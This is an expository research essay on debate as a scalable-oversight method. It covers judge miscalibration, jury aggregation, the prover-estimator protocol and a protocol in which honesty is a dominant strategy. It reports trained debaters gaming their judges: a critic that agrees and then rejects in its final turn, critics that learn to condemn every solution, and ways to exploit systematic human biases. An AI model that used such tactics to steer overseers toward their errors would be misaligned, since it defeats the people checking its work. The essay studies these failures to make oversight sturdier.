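Many training methods sample several solutions to the same problem and compare each one's reward with the group's average. Let a be the average reward for correct solutions, b the average reward for wrong ones, and c the share of solutions that are correct. The group's average reward is b + c(a − b). On average, a correct solution earns (1 − c)(a − b) more than this, and a wrong one earns c(a − b) less. If the judge becomes harsher and lowers a and b by the same amount, these differences stay the same. The proposer learns to be correct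 as long as a is greater than b.

If the judge only accepts or rejects, a − b is the share of correct solutions it accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts. Statisticians call this Youden's index, J. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives the same result for training on unreliable automatic graders. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes methods that also divide each group's rewards by their standard deviation, and finds that the direction of learning still depends on J. The proposer improves if J is positive, drifts if it is zero, and gets worse if it is negative.

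The next table compares two imaginary judges, one early in training and one after the critic has learned to call every solution wrong. In both cases, 80% of the solutions are correct.

| | Early judge | Late judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 40% | 5% |
| Verdicts that are right | 84% | 43% |
| Youden's index, J | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Correlation between verdict and correctness | 0.50 | 0.23 |

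The late judge is wrong more than half the time, but it is still six times as likely to accept a correct solution as a wrong one. The proposer therefore receives a weaker signal, but one that still points in the right direction. The last row gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used to track their judge. It equals J times the square root of c(1 − c)/(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all solutions the judge accepts. A fall in this coefficient therefore usually means that the proposer is learning from a weaker signal, even if the judge's overall accuracy has changed for other reasons.

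When a critic wins against almost every solution, as Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted critic did, a and b are both close to zero and the proposer has little to learn from. Dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the small remaining difference, but it would also enlarge the random variation in the judge's votes.

A dishonest critic may be acceptable to a developer who keeps only the proposer. Kenton and colleagues take this view. They discard everything after the proposer's first answer once training ends. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts are, though they would have preferred a critic that relied less on capital letters and more on finding mistakes. A developer who also wanted honest critics, or who planned to show the debates to users, would have more reason to worry.

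The argument about J is limited because it treats all wrong solutions alike. Suppose the late judge accepts only 5% of wrong solutions overall, but 60% of those written in some unusual way that the proposer rarely uses. The judge accepts 30% of correct solutions, so the proposer earns twice as much from one of these unusual wrong solutions as from an ordinary correct one. Training will make such solutions more common, even though J was positive at the start. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. Kenton and colleagues' solver found systematic errors when it had no critic. A critic can prevent this only if its attacks succeed more often against these unusual wrong solutions than against correct ones.

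## What can restore the incentive when the judge is miscalibrated?

Under the linear payoff, honest argument remains the best strategy if truth's value exceeds one half by more than the judge's largest error on any transcript the debaters can reach. To restore the incentive, developers have to reduce that error or raise truth's value. They can recalibrate the judge, change the rules, add judges, or redesign the debate so that the judge answers easier questions.

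### Recalibrating the judge on fresh debates

To recalibrate a judge during training, a developer has the current debaters argue over questions with known answers and records the judge's credence after each debate. The developer then fits a correction that replaces each credence with how often answers given that credence were right, and rewards the debaters with the corrected number. After more training, the developer repeats this with new debates.

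A correction can help even if it never reverses the order of the judge's credences. The earlier judge with rare, confident mistakes gave the true answer 0.6 in 90% of debates and 0.01 in the rest, where the false answer got 0.99. The answer it favoured was therefore right 90% of the time, and such a correction would replace both 0.6 and 0.99 with 0.9. This would raise the true answer's average linear payoff from 0.541 to 0.82. A liar would then have to trigger the mistake in more than half of all debates to gain from it, whereas 17% was enough before.

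This kind of correction can't distinguish between transcripts that receive the same credence, even if the quotations are explained in one and not in the other. To distinguish between them, the developer has to retrain the judge on the transcripts themselves or correct its credences within many groups of transcripts, as multicalibration does.

Either way, the main difficulty is getting labels that are correct answers, because a judge trained on human verdicts learns to repeat human mistakes. For questions without an answer key, the developer has to assume that a correction fitted on other questions also works on these. New tactics also start out rare. If one appears in 1% of debates, 500 fresh debates contain about five examples. Even if the side using the tactic is right only half the time, there is almost a one-in-five chance that it is right in at least four of those five debates, so the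 tactic could easily look reliable.

The debaters can also adapt again as soon as the judge is corrected. In an example from Wang, a judge was calibrated on answers a model gave before training, then assessed an answer the model gave at training step 22. The model had worked out 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550 and left out a doubling, so it answered 1,550 instead of 12,000. The judge gave this answer a probability of 0.68, far above its acceptance threshold of 0.24. The judge had already accepted one of the model's two wrong answers to the same problem before training, so training was not the only cause of this mistake.

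Recalibrating the judge on fresh labels would lower its credence in answers like this one, but would not teach it arithmetic. If a judge cannot tell true answers from false ones, and both are equally common, recalibration moves its probability for every answer to 0.5. This removes the incentive to lie, but debaters still have no incentive to be honest because they get the same reward either way.

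The procedure works best in small games. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a version of the 2018 pixel experiment in which a judge sees only 4 of an image's 36 cells, and the agents choosing the cells play perfectly against that judge. The experimenters trained judges on the cells these agents chose, and the judges ended up close to the best possible policy. The game had two advantages that debates in ordinary language lack: every image came with a correct label, and a computer could work out perfect play.

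Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale to more capable models better than repeated updates to a reward model would, because debate uses the trained model itself to help the judge. They did not compare the two methods.

### Changing turns and penalties

Some errors depend on the order of the speeches, and a designer can partly cancel these without knowing the correct answers. Suppose the evidence favours the truth by 2 to 1, and speaking last triples a debater's odds. The judge then gives the truth a probability of 0.86 if the honest debater speaks last and 0.40 if the liar does. Running the debate in both orders and averaging the two probabilities gives 0.63. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the original odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67.

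Carro and colleagues took two precautions of this kind. Their debaters wrote each round's speeches at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds, and the researchers prepared every debate in both orders. They avoided alternating turns because judges in their earlier work had favoured the second speaker. But they didn't run an alternating version for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the precautions helped.

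Swapping the order is harder when one side proposes and the other criticises. In one training run on competition mathematics, a critic with the last word learned to agree with a solution at first and reject it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The researchers suggested making the final statements simultaneous but had not tested this. It would remove the critic's advantage, but each side could still save a new claim for its final statement, when the other could not reply. A judge could ignore such claims if it could recognise them as new.

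The same researchers suggested a large penalty for critics whose objections the proposer shows to be spurious, but they did not test this either. Whether it would work depends on how well the judge can tell spurious objections from valid ones. Suppose a spurious objection to a correct solution raises the critic's reward from 0.2 to 0.6, and the judge recognises it as spurious half the time. The penalty then has to exceed 0.8 to deter the critic. If the judge recognises only one spurious objection in ten, the penalty has to exceed 4. Suppose this judge also mistakes one valid objection in five for a spurious one. The expected penalty for pointing out a real error is then at least 0.8, which may be more than the critic gains by pointing it out, in which case the critic does best to say nothing.

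Silent critics could lead the judge to accept more wrong answers, which is the more common kind of error. In 14 of the 20 conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the judge's errors were acceptances of wrong answers. However, the critics in that paper had not trained against the judge. When critics have learned to condemn everything, as in the experiment by Wells and colleagues, wrongful rejections become the larger problem and a penalty is more useful.

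Kenton and colleagues have better evidence for the word limits and extra reply they tested, but they call for less restrictive ways to balance the game.

### Judging by jury

Debaters can steer an argument toward a judge's systematic errors. A jury can reduce the judge's largest error if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining their judgments can amplify errors they share. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, makes this case in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026). Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) for the same argument.

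Suppose truth's value before a reliable judge is 0.68, and each of five jurors has one blind spot that lowers their credence in the truth by 0.4. If the blind spots all differ, a liar who exploits one of them moves the jury's average by only 0.08, which is less than the margin of 0.18. If all five jurors share the same blind spot, exploiting it moves the average by the full 0.4. Different blind spots offer limited protection, because a liar who exploits three of them in one speech moves the average by 0.24, which exceeds the margin.

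Averaging the jurors' credences is a safer basis for the reward than a majority verdict, because averaging leaves a shared error at its original size, while a majority vote can enlarge it. If a shared bias leaves each of seven jurors with a 40% chance of being right on a question, and their remaining errors are independent, the majority will be right only 29% of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury with people and with language models, and gave the model jurors true or false general beliefs about the topic beforehand. Some juries voted without discussion, and others deliberated. In a confidence-weighted vote, the votes of jurors who said they were more confident counted for more.

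| Jury | Before the debate | After the debate | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| People, confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| People, deliberation | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of one model, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Three copies, confidence-weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Seven copies, deliberation | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
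| Seven jurors from varied models, deliberation | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The confidence-weighted vote among people was the most accurate method, and its gain of about 19 percentage points was statistically significant. Most of that gain came from the debate, though. The researchers formed the votes from judgments already collected from individuals, who were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Combining those judgments added about one point with a majority vote and four with a weighted one. Three independent jurors with that accuracy would have reached 66.7% by majority vote.

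Weighting by confidence worked because confident people were more often right, with 75% accuracy among those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher. But a debater trained against such a jury would have a reason to make jurors confident in wrong answers, since one very sure juror could outweigh two doubtful ones.

None of the model juries became significantly more accurate from start to finish, and seven jurors were no better than three. When three copies of a model had to reach a consensus, deliberation lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was right. In panels of copies, jurors in a correct minority gave way more often than jurors in a mistaken one. In panels that varied both the models and their assigned personas, jurors in a mistaken minority gave way more often. Deliberation raised the accuracy of the seven-member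 varied panels by 6 points, though about half of that only made up for what they had lost during the debate. Because the models and personas varied together, the experiment can't show which kind of variety mattered.

Language models may also share a tendency to accept wrong answers, which a vote would not remove. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, found that about 60 to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges were wrong answers accepted as correct.

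The debaters did not train against the juries, so these results provide little evidence about the largest error a jury would make on transcripts that debaters trained against it could produce.

### Prover-estimator debate

Another way to reduce the judge's error is to give the judge only small questions. The difficulty is obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can find. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, Alice, is the prover, and another, Bob, is the estimator.

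1. Alice splits a claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or correct. The debate continues with that claim.
4. In round k, the judge checks whether Bob's new probabilities are consistent with the probability Bob had given the claim they came from. Alice gains an amount proportional to rᵏ if they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, and loses that amount otherwise. Alice neither gains nor loses after calling Bob's probability correct.
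5. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice gains or loses in the same way.

Bob receives the negative of Alice's total. The number r is greater than 2, so a late success outweighs all earlier losses. With r = 3, the stakes in three rounds are 3, 9 and 27.

Suppose Alice truthfully claims that most of 99 papers support an assumption, and lists 66 that do. Bob gives the overall claim a probability of only 0.1. If Bob then gives the 66 papers high probabilities, those probabilities contradict the 0.1, and Alice wins the round for having said it was too low. If Bob gives them low probabilities, Alice picks one of the underrated papers and continues from there. Bob has to start telling the truth at some point, or the judge will read the evidence and contradict Bob in the last round.

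Suppose Alice makes a false claim that depends on ten steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither model knows which. Bob can give the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 0.9. These numbers are consistent, and Alice can't find a step where Bob's estimate is wrong in a predictable direction. The payoffs have to be set so that Alice gains nothing on average by betting against such an estimate. The proof constructs Bob's probabilities by repeatedly playing Alice against a copy of itself.

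The same example shows why the protocol has to assume that arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of an argument's parts cannot greatly change the probability of its conclusion. If all ten steps were true, Bob could still answer 0 for the conclusion and 0.9 for each step. Bob would be completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.1 on each step, which leaves Alice little to win. The example with 66 papers is more stable because at least 17 papers would have to fail to overturn the majority. Bob would therefore have to underrate the 66 papers by an average of at least 0.26 to deny the conclusion.

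*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* originally defined stability through conditional probabilities, which take the truth of other parts as given. This left an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the error by using each part's overall probability instead.

An honest Alice needs a stable argument to win, but Bob doesn't need one to keep a dishonest Alice's reward close to zero. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They leave open how often real questions meet that condition, and whether a person could tell that the pieces of evidence are independent.

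The guarantee also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. An honest Alice with a stable argument beats every Bob, but the strategy Bob needs to beat a dishonest Alice depends on how she plays. In training, Bob therefore has to adapt each time Alice changes her strategy.

Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) tried this with small language models on the QuALITY stories. They updated the estimator in every iteration, using the Brier score and labels from larger models, and the prover in every fifth iteration. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its calibration did not reliably improve. The prover hardly changed, so changes in the prover cannot explain the failure. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim, and the labels were noisy. Guan and Hou do not think the result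 refutes the theory, but it shows that training an estimator to give honest probabilities for free-form claims can fail even when a developer has labels for every claim.

### Barnes's objection and the replies

Beth Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the proof in comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but called the paper's title "a bit misleading". Barnes thought the result should not greatly change anyone's opinion of whether such arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, asked why not, given that the protocol stops dishonest arguments from winning.

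Barnes replied that anyone could achieve that much by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples. The stability condition seemed to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes still hoped that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, or that a better protocol might detect when the debaters would easily find a flaw if one existed.

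Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said that experiments since the original work had been too weak to detect the problem. He also said that an honest Alice needs a stable, compact argument whose smaller claims she can answer correctly, and that Bob must know what Alice knows. The two could be copies of one model, but a stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob could not handle.

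When a true answer has only a delicate proof, this protocol reduces the reward for lying, but the true answer still earns no more than a false one.

### A protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that covers the same class of arguments but does not require Bob to estimate anything. Alice states which parts of a claim are true. Bob then either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those parts, or picks one part to argue about next.

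Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by fractional block sensitivity, the ρ of the earlier examples. To calculate it, Bob gives every part a weight of zero or more, so that any set of parts whose errors could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights that make the total over all parts as small as possible, and that total is ρ. He then picks a part at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the parts Alice has misstated have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

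For claims about 99 papers, the weights are easy to find.

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would overturn it | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support the assumption, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 50 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 support it, and all are necessary | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

In an argument three levels deep, the chance of exposing a false answer in one run is at least 1/ρ³. If the rules capped ρ at 4, Alice would lose immediately by making either of the last two arguments, even if the conclusion were true.

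Honesty is a dominant strategy here, so neither debater needs to predict the other's behaviour. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, whatever Bob does. An honest Bob uses the same sampling procedure against every dishonest Alice, and he will almost certainly expose the false answer if the debate runs often enough. Li and colleagues expect training to find such strategies more easily than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

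The conditions on Alice are demanding because she must be able to find a low-sensitivity breakdown at every level and answer each smaller claim correctly. Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. To be right at least 95% of the time on an argument with ρ = 4 and three levels, a checker needs at least 58 human judgments. This is true even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole argument. Some results in computer science avoid such limits by using details of how the source of the answers works, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this with human judgment.

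### What the proofs ask of human judges

Both proofs assume that the final human judgment is correct. In prover-estimator debate, the judge also has to decide whether sets of probabilities are consistent. Li and colleagues' protocol replaces that task with a calculation, but people still have to agree that the smaller claims would settle the larger one. For example, they might have to agree that support from most published papers is enough to justify an assumption.

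Repeating a debate to catch lies also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In the earlier example with about 300 runs, suppose Alice loses if any run goes against it, and the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in a thousand. An honest Alice would then lose 26% of the time, or 95% of the time if the judge wrongly rejected one in a hundred.

A developer could tolerate random judging errors by allowing Alice a few losses. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the debaters can seek them out. A dishonest Bob could keep choosing the claims that people wrongly reject. A developer could prevent this by having a program choose the claims at random. But Alice still writes the claims, and she could build a false argument whose only flaws are ones that people reliably miss.

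Charlie Steiner raised a similar objection to prover-estimator debate in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. If people always rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable, Alice can word her claims to exploit that bias. Bob could try to predict the human answer instead of the truth, but human answers may be inconsistent, so Alice could catch him either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting an earlier estimate.

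Irving agreed that this is a big issue. Systematic bias could make even the exhaustive procedure from the safety case sketch unsafe, and matching that procedure's answers would then not make debate safe. Irving was especially concerned about AI systems that do safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety methods.

A debate protocol might tolerate some of these errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers how to strengthen debate if people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions and no one knows which ones. In a comment, Wei Dai asked how a developer would choose a value for ε. Experiments can estimate it only on questions with known answers.
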